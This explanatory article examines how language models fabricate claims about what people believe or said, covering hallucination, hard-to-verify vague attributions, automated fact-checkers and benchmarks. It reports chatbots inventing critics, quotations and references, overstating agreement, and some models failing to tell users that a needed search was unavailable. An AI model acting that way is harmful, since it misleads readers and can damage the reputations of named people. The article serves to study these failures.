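# Fabricated claims by AI models about what other people believe or have said

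## What claims about other people's views are and how they can be false

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write that critics object to a policy, that newspapers have covered a scandal, that most economists agree on something, or that a senator used certain words. Sometimes nobody said or believed any such thing, and the model had no basis for the claim. Researchers usually classify these errors as "hallucination", along with wrong dates and non-existent books. But claims about people's views have a different structure from claims about dates, and can be false in more ways.

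Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Ilse Varden, mayor of the fictional town of Port Ellery, and the model writes, "Critics have accused her of favouring developers, and local media reported a backlash." This sentence contains two *attributed claims*, which are statements that some person, group or outlet said, believes or reported something. A *first-order claim*, such as "Varden approved eleven building permits last year", is about the world itself rather than other people's views of it.

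### Source, cue and content

Pareti's *PARC 3.0*, a collection of nearly 20,000 attributions from Wall Street Journal articles, splits each attribution into a source (whoever supposedly holds the view), a cue (the words that link the source to the view) and a content (the view itself). In the first half of the sentence about the mayor, the source is "critics", the cue is "have accused", and the content is that Varden favours developers. In the second half, the source is "local media", the cue is "reported", and the content is "a backlash".

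A claim about someone's views doesn't have to report anything they said. In *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, Newell, Margolin and Ruths include intentions, beliefs, perceptions and sentiments alongside statements, so "her neighbours distrust her" is an attributed claim, just as a quotation is. The cue, meaning the word or phrase that signals the attribution, can also reveal the writer's own position. In *Annotating Attribution Relations across Languages and Genres*, Pareti sorts cues on this basis: "say" is neutral, "admit" commits the writer to the content being true, and "lie" commits the writer to its being false. "Critics have exposed her favouritism" therefore presents the favouritism as real, while "critics have accused her of favouritism" does not.

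The second half of the mayor sentence contains one attribution inside another. The media reported a backlash, which is itself a hostile opinion held by unnamed people. Pareti treats this nesting as a kind of distance, since the reader gets the inner content at third hand and each source along the way may be biased or mistaken.

It can also be unclear where the attributed content ends. If the model had written, "Critics have accused her of favouring developers, who paid for much of her campaign," readers couldn't tell whether the critics mentioned the campaign money or the model added it. Human reporters produce the same ambiguity. In one of Pareti's examples, workers describe clouds of blue dust in a factory, and the next clause, about exhaust fans, could be the workers' remark or the reporter's.

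### Whether the content is true, and whether anyone said it

Does Varden favour developers? Has anyone accused her of it? The answers can come apart, which gives four combinations.

- **The content is true and the source said it.** A tenants' group complained, and the planning records bear the complaint out.
- **The content is false and the source said it.** The group complained, but the records show that Varden treats developers like everyone else. The model's sentence is then an accurate report of a false rumour.
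- **The content is true and nobody said it.** Varden does favour developers, through quiet phone calls that no one has noticed. The model has stated a real fact and made up the people who pointed it out. A reader who somehow confirmed the phone calls would find the sentence vindicated, and would still be wrong to think that the mayor faces open opposition.
- **The content is false and nobody said it.** Both the favouritism and the critics are inventions.

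Readers easily confuse the two questions because writers mention sources for different reasons. Often a writer cites a source to support a claim. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) gives the example of a speaker who cites environmental scientists for the claim that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%, which is mainly a claim about diets. In other sentences, the writer is reporting on the source. *FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025), a study of 3,226 news sentences, gives the example of Elon Musk remarking after a rocket test that Starship would one day land on Mars. The reporter is telling readers about Musk, not using his authority to prove anything about Mars. "Critics have accused her" can serve as evidence about the mayor's conduct or as news about her reputation. If there are no critics, the news about her reputation is false and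 the sentence gives no evidence about her conduct.

A *fabricated attribution* is an attributed claim for which the writer had no evidence that the source said or believed the content. It can still be true by chance. Nearly every mayor has critics, and complaints about developers are common, so a model with no information about Varden has a decent chance of being right if it writes the sentence anyway, but the sentence is still a fabrication. This makes fabricated attributions hard to count, because outsiders can usually check only whether support for a claim exists, not whether the model had any.

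### From exact quotations to "most experts"

Attributed claims differ in how definite the source is. The table lists them from most to least definite and adds an invented councillor and newspaper to the example.

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to exist for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of a named person | Councillor Tom Reyes said, "She has never turned a developer away." | Reyes saying those words |
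| Paraphrase of a named person | Reyes said the mayor is too close to developers. | Reyes saying something with that meaning |
| Report credited to an outlet | The *Port Ellery Gazette* reported a backlash. | A story in the *Gazette* |
| Accusation or controversy with no named party | She has faced accusations of favouritism. | At least one accuser, somewhere |
| Belief of an unnamed group | Observers see her as a friend of developers. | Some people who count as observers and think so |
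| Quantified consensus | Most planning experts consider her policy a mistake. | A majority of some set of experts who hold that opinion |

Some claims fall between two rows of the table. "Local media reported a backlash" names no outlet, so it is vaguer than the *Gazette* version. The vaguer the source, the less a reader can look up. The last row is slightly odd because "most" makes the claim stricter without making the source more specific. "Some planning experts consider her policy a mistake" is true if two of them do, whereas the version with "most" is false if only 40% do, although it would take a survey to find out. Both versions are *vague attributions*, which are claims attributed to an unnamed group.

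Vague sources are normal in professional journalism. In Pareti's Wall Street Journal collection, only 40% of the sources are proper names. Another 30.7% are common nouns such as "analysts" or "an official", and 7.7% of the attributions have no explicit source, as when a reporter writes "reportedly". Mor-Lan and colleagues found a higher share of named sources, 64%, in news from 2020 to 2022, but they counted only sources that back up a factual claim. These shares are rough estimates. When Newell and colleagues rechecked 56 of the Wall Street Journal articles, they found that the original annotators had missed most of the attributions. Their own collection, from coverage of the 2016 US presidential campaign, has about one attribution for every 32 words, so the news that models learn to write from contains one every sentence or two.

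### Errors that resemble fabrication

*Misattribution* is crediting real words or views to the wrong source. An example would be if Reyes did complain about developers, but the model attributed the complaint to another councillor. People often do this with famous quotations, which they tend to credit to someone more famous than whoever came up with them.

An *altered quotation* puts words in quotation marks that differ from what the source said. The best-known legal case on the subject is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in an article by the journalist Janet Malcolm. According to the decision's official summary, quotation marks generally indicate a verbatim reproduction. An invented quotation can injure someone by crediting them with an untrue assertion, or by suggesting a bad trait or an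 attitude they don't hold. For a public figure to win a libel case, though, the change must materially alter the meaning, as Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* explains. Newsrooms have tended to be stricter than the courts. In *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times article on newspapers' rules, a Washington Post editor described the Post's policy as "you do not change quotes and you certainly do not make up quotes."

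*Attribution loss* is the reverse of fabrication. The model drops a real source and states its opinion as fact. The tenants' group says that Varden favours developers, and the model writes only that Varden favours developers. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, saw this when they questioned three AI tools about documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. A tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. They also describe a partial form, in which the model hedges with a phrase like "is seen as" without saying who holds that view.

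A vague claim about other people's views can be honest. A reporter who has read three angry letters to the *Gazette* and writes "some residents object" has evidence, and may have good reasons to leave the names out. A model that summarises the same letters in the same words hasn't fabricated anything either. If it wrote that sentence with no letters to go on, the sentence would be a fabrication, so readers can't tell from the wording alone whether a claim is fabricated.

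People relied on unnamed authorities long before language models existed. Phrases that do this are usually called *weasel words*, a term that first appeared in print in 1900, in a short story by Stewart Chaplin that compares such words to a weasel that sucks out an egg and leaves the shell. "Some people say" and "researchers believe" imply that somebody holds a view without naming anyone who could deny it. Wikipedia's editors tag phrases like these, and Ganter and Strube (2009), in *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, used the tags to train a program to detect hedged sentences. They found that most of the tagged phrases fell into a few groups: vague quantities of people or evidence ("experts", "many"), passive constructions that hide the authority ("it is said"), and weakening adverbs such as "probably". The term therefore covers more than vague attribution, since "probably" on its own attributes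 nothing to anyone. Some people invent the authority instead. In 2009, hoaxers created a "Levitt Institute" and got Australian media to report its finding that Sydney was the country's most naive city.

### How a language model comes to write such a sentence

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing that uses weasel words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs text from across the internet through a neural network and adjusts the strength of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. Most language models are trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from everything before it. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by scoring its answers with a *reward* that makes good ones more likely in future. The finished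 model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. After "Critics have accused the mayor of", the words "favouring developers" are a likely continuation for almost any mayor, and this basic procedure doesn't include checking whether the critics exist.

*Hallucination* is the usual name for output that is false or unsupported but reads as if the model knew it. Definitions differ on whether the output must be false. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that don't exist, uses the word for fluent text without factual support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. A guess about Varden's critics that happens to be true is a hallucination by the first definition but not by the second. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer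 only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. If the user pastes in an article where Reyes praises the mayor and the model's summary has Reyes attacking her, the error is intrinsic. If the model invents critics who don't exist, the error is extrinsic. Newer models hallucinate less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, though that measure combines factual errors of every kind.

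A chatbot combines a model with other software, which often lets it search the web. Without search, the model has only what training left in its weights, and it can't retrieve a document in which anyone criticises Varden. With search, the system fetches pages and adds them to the text that the model continues, so a reader can compare the answer with the pages. Search generally helps. On FActScore, a test built on short biographies, gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. But a search for Varden may turn up nothing about critics, and the model can still guess; Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models with search. The search may also fail without the user knowing. OpenAI gave its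 models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

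## Why these claims are harder to verify than claims about the world

A reader who doubts that Varden approved eleven building permits last year can ask the town for its permit register, which covers every permit and so settles the question either way. There is no complete record of what her critics have said, so the claim that "critics have accused her of favouring developers" is harder to check. An hour of searching might turn up an angry letter in the *Gazette*, which would confirm the claim, but finding nothing would not show that it is false.

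### What a search can miss

These claims are harder to verify partly because of their logical form. The sentence about critics is true if one or two accusers exist anywhere. To refute it, a fact-checker would have to rule out every resident, former colleague and anonymous commenter, and nobody has a complete list of them. Some claims about the world have the same form ("there's a rare orchid somewhere in the county"). But a claim about one person's age or one year's permits has a single right answer, so finding that answer is enough to check the claim.

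The problem mostly goes away when the claims are about a *closed document set*, a fixed collection in which a reader can look up everything the sources said. If a user pastes in six articles and asks what the critics said, a reader can check all six and establish that no critics appear in them. Naming the source also helps, because a named person, such as Councillor Reyes, can deny having said something.

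Much speech leaves no record. People complain about mayors in pubs, on the phone and at meetings where nobody takes minutes. Other complaints are made in writing but can't be found with a search engine, because they are in private chat groups, deleted posts or the paper archive of a local weekly. Issuing a building permit, by contrast, creates a document.

Claims about beliefs are even harder to verify. "Observers see her as a friend of developers" could be true even if no observer ever said so, and a public statement is only indirect evidence of what the speaker thinks. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) built *AFaCTA*, a tool that helps annotators pick out checkable statements, mostly in political speeches. They classed a tweet about the motives of Democrats and the media as unverifiable because no objective evidence could establish those motives. But they accepted a governor's remark that recent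 years had been "especially trying" for medical staff, since data on workload and stress are relevant to it. So some claims about people's inner states can be checked when somebody has collected the data, but nobody surveys observers about a small-town mayor.

Paraphrases are also harder to verify than exact quotations. A quotation can be checked by comparing the words, but checking a paraphrase requires a judgement about meaning, which can depend on context that the paraphrase left out. Suppose Reyes told the council that he'd like the mayor to meet tenants as often as she meets builders. Many readers would say this supports the claim "Reyes said the mayor is too close to developers", but Reyes might disagree. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a John Smith who expresses support for government regulation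 during a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly conclude that the original sentence was false.

Words like "most" and "widely" also make these claims harder to verify. Whether most planning experts consider her policy a mistake depends on who counts as an expert, which could be every member of a professional body or only the handful of people who have studied Port Ellery. "Widely" is even harder to check because it has no agreed threshold. If two newspapers and a union attack a policy, some people would call it widely criticised and others wouldn't, even if they agreed on who said what.

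### What an empty search is worth

A small calculation shows how much these obstacles matter. Suppose that 70% of a model's claims are real and that a search never finds support for the rest. Suppose also that a search finds support for 95% of the real first-order claims, but for only 60% of the real attributed claims, because so much speech is unrecorded or hard to find. These numbers are only illustrative. For 1,000 claims of each kind, they give:

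| | First-order claims | Attributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and the search finds support | 665 | 420 |
| Real, but the search finds nothing | 35 | 280 |
| Not real, and the search finds nothing | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that a claim is real after an empty search | 35 of 335, or 10% | 280 of 580, or 48% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of claims that are real and $s$ is the share of real claims for which a search finds support, then

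$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

An empty search should therefore lower a reader's confidence from 70% to 10% for a first-order claim, but only to 48% for an attributed claim. A reader who treated every empty search as proof of fabrication would be wrong about one time in ten for first-order claims and nearly half the time for attributed ones.

Searching harder helps only up to a point. If 30% of the real attributed claims rest on speech that nobody recorded, $s$ can't exceed 70%, and even a perfect search that finds nothing leaves a 41% chance that the claim is real. The result also depends on the starting assumption. Nearly every mayor has critics, so 90% might be a better starting guess than 70% for the sentence about Varden. If the 60% search then found nothing, there would still be a 78% chance that the critics exist.

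### When later articles copy the invention

The calculation assumed that a search never finds support for an invented claim, which is too optimistic. Suppose a website publishes the model's sentence about Varden's critics and a local blog repeats it. A later search returns both, and they look like independent reports, a problem journalists call *circular reporting*.

People repeated unverified claims long before language models. In 1994 Geraldine Hoff Doyle said she had been the model for "We Can Do It!", an American wartime poster from 1943. Many outlets repeated the story without checking it, which made it look well established. In 2015 the researcher James Kimble found an original print of the photograph behind the story. Its caption named another woman, Naomi Parker, and dated the picture to a time when Doyle was still at school. The caption could correct this error because it concerned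 a fact about the world, but no such record exists to correct a claim about a critic who never spoke.

Even attributions that are easy to check can stay wrong for decades. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Writers increasingly cited it as evidence about people taking painkillers at home, whom the letter didn't cover. As of a 2017 count, it had been cited 608 times. Many of the people citing it evidently hadn't read it, though doing so would have taken only a minute.

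Suppose a search finds support for 20% of the fabricated claims in the example above because other pages have copied them. Then 60 of the 480 attributed claims that seem confirmed are fabrications, or one in eight. The date of the supporting page matters a lot, because a page that appeared after the model's answer may be repeating it.

Repetition can also make an attributed claim come true. If many sites repeat that Varden approved eleven permits, the number in the register doesn't change. But if residents read that critics accuse her of favouring developers, some of them may start accusing her too. A fact-checker may then find real critics, even though there were none when the model wrote the sentence.

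### What automated fact-checkers do with these sentences

Long answers can contain dozens of claims, so researchers who measure hallucination often use software to check them. The software usually splits an answer into short claims, looks for evidence on each, and then judges whether each is right. It can mishandle a sentence about critics' views when splitting the answer or when judging the claims.

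*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people, split them into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) and checked these against Wikipedia. A model's score is the percentage of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific information instead of vague claims, so the test mostly avoided sentences like the one about Varden's critics.

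PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, copied a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as its own statement. Of 30 PerplexityAI errors that researchers examined, five were subjective statements like this one. Another seven could be found only by reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia lacked something it should have included if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. By that standard, an accusation missing from Wikipedia would count as an error even if someone had made it.

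SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses Google Search instead of a fixed source (*HalluLens*, 2025). According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE splits text using almost the same instructions as FActScore, then replaces unclear references such as "he" with names and drops claims it judges irrelevant. It extracts nearly everything, including statements as empty as "*All My Sons* has key themes". Replacing "he" works because the name appears elsewhere in the answer, but there is no name to substitute for "critics".

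Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran SAFE and VeriScore on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, SAFE extracted claims from 98.7% of sentences and VeriScore from 40.4%. Human annotators thought about 63% of the sentences contained something checkable. VeriScore therefore skips many sentences, and a fabricated attribution in any of them can't affect the score.

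Song and colleagues had people compare 320 extracted claims with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the undecided cases into one "unsupported" category. They then read the full pages and searched again for 15 of the undecided claims, which confirmed one, weakly contradicted another and left 13 unresolved. An "unsupported" verdict from VeriScore therefore rarely means that someone has shown the claim to be false. This difficulty isn't limited to claims about what people believe or have said, since most of the published examples are claims about the world.

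Newer claim extractors have explicit rules about attribution. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, must keep a view attached to its named speaker. If John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the extracted claim has to be about John, because "transparent communication is important" is a different claim. Claimify can also accept views attributed to vague groups. In one example from its instructions, "some economists" expect a regulation to double production costs immediately and others expect a gradual rise, and the model is supposed to leave the sentence unchanged. The claim is then eligible for checking, but a fact-checker would still have to decide which economists to look for.

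Other examples in the instructions change the attribution. One changes "AI is frequently discussed" in a certain context to "AI is discussed", which is easier to verify because it's hardly a claim. Another changes "some stress AI's benefits" to "Some experts stress AI's benefits", although neither the question nor the visible part of the answer mentions experts.

Claimify also discards sentences that it can't interpret with confidence. One of these attributed to CNN the view that solar power is among the best answers to the climate crisis, and included a prediction that solar could dominate the US grid within ten years. Claimify couldn't determine whether the prediction was CNN's or the writer's, or when the ten years began, so it dropped the whole sentence, and nobody would check whether CNN had said any of it.

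Extraction can introduce new errors about who said what. Metropolitansky and Larson report that a model split a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed and produced a claim about light that didn't mention Einstein. In another case, an answer said that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower. An extracted claim added that these critics were at the 1889 World's Fair, and the model checking the extraction accepted it.

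*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the extractor treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about speech, even if Y is speculation, but exclude speculation that has no source. The extractor would drop "Varden may resign" but keep "critics say Varden may resign". This helps if the next step looks for the critics, but not if it only looks for news about a resignation. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires the extractor to keep the reporting verb and never turn a reported intention into an event. It checks this with a list of 27 verb forms. The core 18 include "said", "denied" and "warned", but not "accused" or "believed".

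The claim "Critics have accused her of favouring developers" could therefore disappear before anyone checks it, or reach the fact-checker as "Varden favours developers". If it survives intact, the search will often find nothing, and FActScore and VeriScore would then count it as an error under their rules. For the 1,000 attributed claims in the earlier calculation, that would give an error rate of 58%, although only 30% are fabricated.

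### Expert disagreement and model scores in NewsBench

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) uses the opposite rule. It tests four models with web search, in the versions available on 10 May 2026, on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Software extracts claims from the answers and keeps those that are self-contained and specific enough to check. A claim counts as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. The rest count as true, including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement.

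Before scoring any models, the researchers tested whether people with fact-checking experience could apply this standard consistently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts reached only 0.39 on about 300 claims, but 0.83 when they sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic. By the usual convention, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also follow in *VEX-Bench*, 0.8 or more is reliable and anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

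Wilde and colleagues also collected the experts' reasoning, and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. They give the example of an attributed claim that "most states openly say" the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. This should be one of the easier cases, because the UN has a fixed list of 193 members whose governments make speeches on the record. Even so, a fact-checker would need suitable statements from 97 of them, and would have to decide whether a call for more African seats amounts to saying that the Council lacks legitimacy.

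The gap between 0.39 and 0.83 doesn't show that experts disagree more about attributed claims than about other claims, because the lower figure covers claims of every kind and sorting sources into types is a different task. The Security Council example shows how a vague attribution can lead careful fact-checkers to disagree, but not how often this happens.

An AI judge then applied the standard to the four models' answers:

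| Model | Claims per answer | Average share of claims marked false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.86 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

These low rates may well be accurate for claims that a search can contradict, but they are a much weaker measure of fabricated attributions. The specificity filter probably removes many of the vaguest fabrications, and the rest count as true unless something contradicts them. If nothing contradicted any of the 300 fabrications in the earlier calculation, this rule would give an error rate of zero, while FActScore's rule would give 58%. Using such a rule to reward a model in training would also do nothing to discourage these claims.

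The AI judge, however, is stricter than the experts and sometimes marks a claim false when they accepted it. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements and concluded that the judge was right or the claim was truly ambiguous in 60% of them. So the judge may catch some fabricated attributions that the written rule would let through, but it probably also rejects some genuine ones. Without a separate count for attributed claims, it's hard to know which effect is larger.

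NewsBench has a separate score for source quality, which rates the type of each cited source and whether a state controls it. It leaves penalties for fabricated sources to a future version, so an invented report credited to a respected newspaper could still score well.

### Two objections

Perhaps vague claims are hard to refute because they're nearly always true. Suppose Port Ellery has 10,000 residents, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having accused the mayor of favouring developers. The chance that at least one has done so is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%. Even if each resident's chance is only one in ten thousand, the chance that at least one has done so is still 63%.

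This is a good reason not to call such sentences false without further evidence. But readers of "critics have accused her of favouring developers" assume that the criticism is notable enough to mention and that the writer knows of it, not just that at least one person in a town of 10,000 has complained. If the model would write the same sentence about any mayor, readers learn nothing about Varden from it, yet they come away believing that she faces unusual opposition. The sentence is then misleading even if it is literally true, so checking its literal truth won't reveal the problem. The objection also doesn't apply to "most planning experts consider her policy a mistake", because one or two unhappy experts can't make that true.

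The other objection, that some attributed claims are easier to check than many claims about the world, is correct. If the model writes that Reyes said "She has never turned a developer away" at the council meeting of 4 March, and the town publishes full transcripts, a fact-checker can search the transcript for those words in a minute. By contrast, Song and colleagues couldn't settle from search results whether Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Checking that might take a historian.

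Huang and colleagues use criteria that help to separate these cases. They rate articles containing misinformation from 1 to 5 on several scales. One scale measures checkability, from pure opinion to dense, falsifiable assertions. Another measures how hard verification is, from something a reader could debunk within a minute to several claims that need an expert and may be impossible to settle. These scales can also be applied to single claims. The quotation from the council meeting is highly checkable and very easy to verify. "Most planning experts consider her policy a mistake" is checkable in principle, but someone would have to pay for a survey. "Observers see her as a friend of developers" is barely checkable and hard to verify.

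A claim can be hard to check even when it names a real source. When Huang and colleagues had models write misinformation on purpose, some of the articles credited claims to real institutions and government agencies, and an AI fact-checking agent couldn't verify or refute those claims without experts or non-public data. The quotation from Reyes is easy to check because it comes with a date and a complete transcript. If the model had written only that Reyes "has often said" that the mayor never turns developers away, the fact-checker would have to search everything Reyes ever said.

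## How AI-written text attributes views, and why

Researchers can also study attributed claims by comparing how people and language models use them, without checking whether each claim is true. Comparing many texts can reveal habits that a reader wouldn't notice in a single answer, such as frequent references to unnamed experts, but it can't establish how many of those experts exist.

### Unnamed sources in human journalism

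Reporters also leave many sources unnamed, so AI-written text should be compared with news written by people. Mor-Lan and colleagues studied news sentences from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Of the sources they counted, 64% were named and 35% weren't. About two-thirds of the sourced claims paraphrased the source, and the rest quoted it directly. Unsourced factual statements were nearly twice as common as sourced ones.

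Unnamed sources can still be specific. News reports and expert documents make up 24% of them. One example is "a 2013 study" of peppermint oil, which a determined reader could probably find. Officials make up another 17%. For 19%, the annotators couldn't tell what kind of source the reporter meant. These, about 7% of all sources, probably come closest to the "critics" and "observers" in the sentences about Varden.

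*Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025) notes that journalists refer to unnamed groups when they witness an event and report what people there were saying. A reporter at a meeting may write, "Residents shouted that the mayor had sold them out." A language model can't attend a meeting, so it has to take such a sentence from a document or make it up.

### Expert opinion in essays written with AI

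In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Of those with access, 28 were light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 were heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then sorted the arguments in each essay by type. The researchers report that heavy users cited expert opinion more often than people who wrote without AI.

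The statistics behind this result are inconsistent. One caption gives t = −2.78 (p < 0.01) for expert opinion and t = 4.82 (p < 0.0001) for statistical arguments, while another gives 4.82 for both together. The sign of a t-statistic shows which group had the higher average, so two effects in the same direction should have the same sign. Elsewhere in the paper, a negative t means heavy users scored higher than people without AI. By that convention, only the result for statistical arguments has the wrong sign.

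The main text also contradicts the captions. It attributes the expert citations to "LLM-influenced" essays, the paper's term for essays by light users, and says the analysis used a different collection of essays, about self-driving cars. The captions are more likely to be right. Both captions report 69 degrees of freedom, which for this kind of test is the number of people minus two, so the comparison covered 71 people. The 45 people without AI and the 27 heavy users add up to 72, only one more than that.

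Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show that the model caused the difference. The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and people who have the model write most of an essay may differ from those who don't. Psychologists have published well-known research on money and happiness, so the model had real experts to cite. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't report whether the cited experts had said what the essays claimed.

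Another of their findings suggests why appeals to expert opinion might become more common. Pronouns were about 50% rarer in heavy users' essays than in those written without AI, which the researchers interpret as a move away from arguments based on personal experience. A writer can say "I was happier when I earned less" without citing anyone, but an impersonal essay needs another source of authority, and citing "experts" is an easy way to supply it.

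Models can remove attributions as well as add them. In one of the 2021 student essays about self-driving cars, the student listed what "those for" and "those against" the cars argue. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to improve the essay, it dropped both groups and stated the supporters' arguments without attribution. It also added that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks. Readers could take this as the essay's own assessment or as a reference to a study, but the student's draft mentioned no such study.

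Hagar and colleagues found a similar mixture in their test with the TikTok documents. The tools dropped attributions and described sources in ways that the documents didn't support. Most errors didn't involve invented people, organisations or numbers, so a list of invented names would miss them.

### What Wikipedia's editors have noticed

Wikipedia's volunteer editors see a lot of AI-written text because people submit it as articles. *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page by WikiProject AI Cleanup, collects the habits they have noticed. As of April 2026, it listed "experts argue", "observers have cited" and "industry reports" among the phrases to watch for. In one example, an article says a Chinese river is of interest to "researchers and conservationists" without identifying any.

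The page also describes how chatbots exaggerate the number of sources. An article on the BRICS group of countries said that a remark about terrorism "was widely interpreted" as aimed at Pakistan, but cited only one newspaper report. Another article attributed a view of a toy to "toy industry publications such as" two it named, which implies that others agreed, but it cited only those two. These claims have a source, but the wider agreement they imply is fabricated.

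Newer chatbots that can search the web may instead credit a view to a named source. The page's example is a sentence saying that the film critic Roger Ebert "highlighted the lasting influence" of something. According to WikiProject AI Cleanup, chatbots attach such remarks to sources whether or not the sources contain anything similar. An article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide said that ABC News had mentioned it in coverage of nearby incidents, but the reference for that sentence didn't exist.

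A shift from citing "critics" to naming "Roger Ebert" would make fabrications easier to expose, since a reader can look up Ebert's reviews, but also more persuasive to readers who don't check. The page says that heavy emphasis on media coverage is more common in text from tools released in 2025 or later, but it gives no figures.

These observations usefully describe the habits but can't show how common they are. Editors collected the examples because the text looked suspicious, and they often can't confirm that a model wrote it. People also write this way. Wikipedia had enough human-written weasel words in 2009 for Ganter and Strube to train a program on them, and models have since learned from the same articles. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the page advises editors to look for a combination of signs before concluding that a chatbot wrote something.

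### Quotations as a clue to AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether readers could recognise AI-written articles. They took 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write a counterpart to each, given the title, subtitle, desired length and name of the publication. Five people who often used AI for writing then judged all 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once.

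These readers mentioned quotations in 22.3% of their explanations. One complained that in an article by GPT-4o "every expert speaks the same way", which was also how the rest of the article was written. For AI articles that had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing, quotations came up in 33.8% of the correct explanations. The readers had noticed that the quotations always followed the same format, such as appearing only at the end of each paragraph.

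They also noticed that human reporters kept repeating "says", whereas o1-Pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, used words like "notes" and "explains". Unlike the neutral "says", "notes" suggests that the speaker is right, as does "highlighted" in the sentence about Ebert.

The names of the supposed speakers also followed patterns. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1-Pro articles tended to use the names of real people. Real names make an article more convincing, but an invented quotation can then damage the named person's reputation.

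Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, so they have no count of invented quotations. But the models received no interview notes and had no basis for any quotation that wasn't in their training data. The prompt also made quotations hard to avoid, because a news feature without them would look unfinished. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models do when asked for an article without any reporting to work from than of how they answer ordinary questions.

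Most readers wouldn't notice these clues. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised only 56.7% of the AI articles in one batch of 60, and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones as AI. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements on news text from six models and from human writers, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

None of these comparisons measures how often models fabricate attributions. A newspaper story might contain twenty attributed claims, all real, while a chatbot's answer of the same length contains five, two of them invented. A model could also use more attributions than people do because it was trained on more text than they have read and cites it accurately. Measuring fabrication would require tracing each claim to its evidence, which is hard.

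### Imitation of news and encyclopedias

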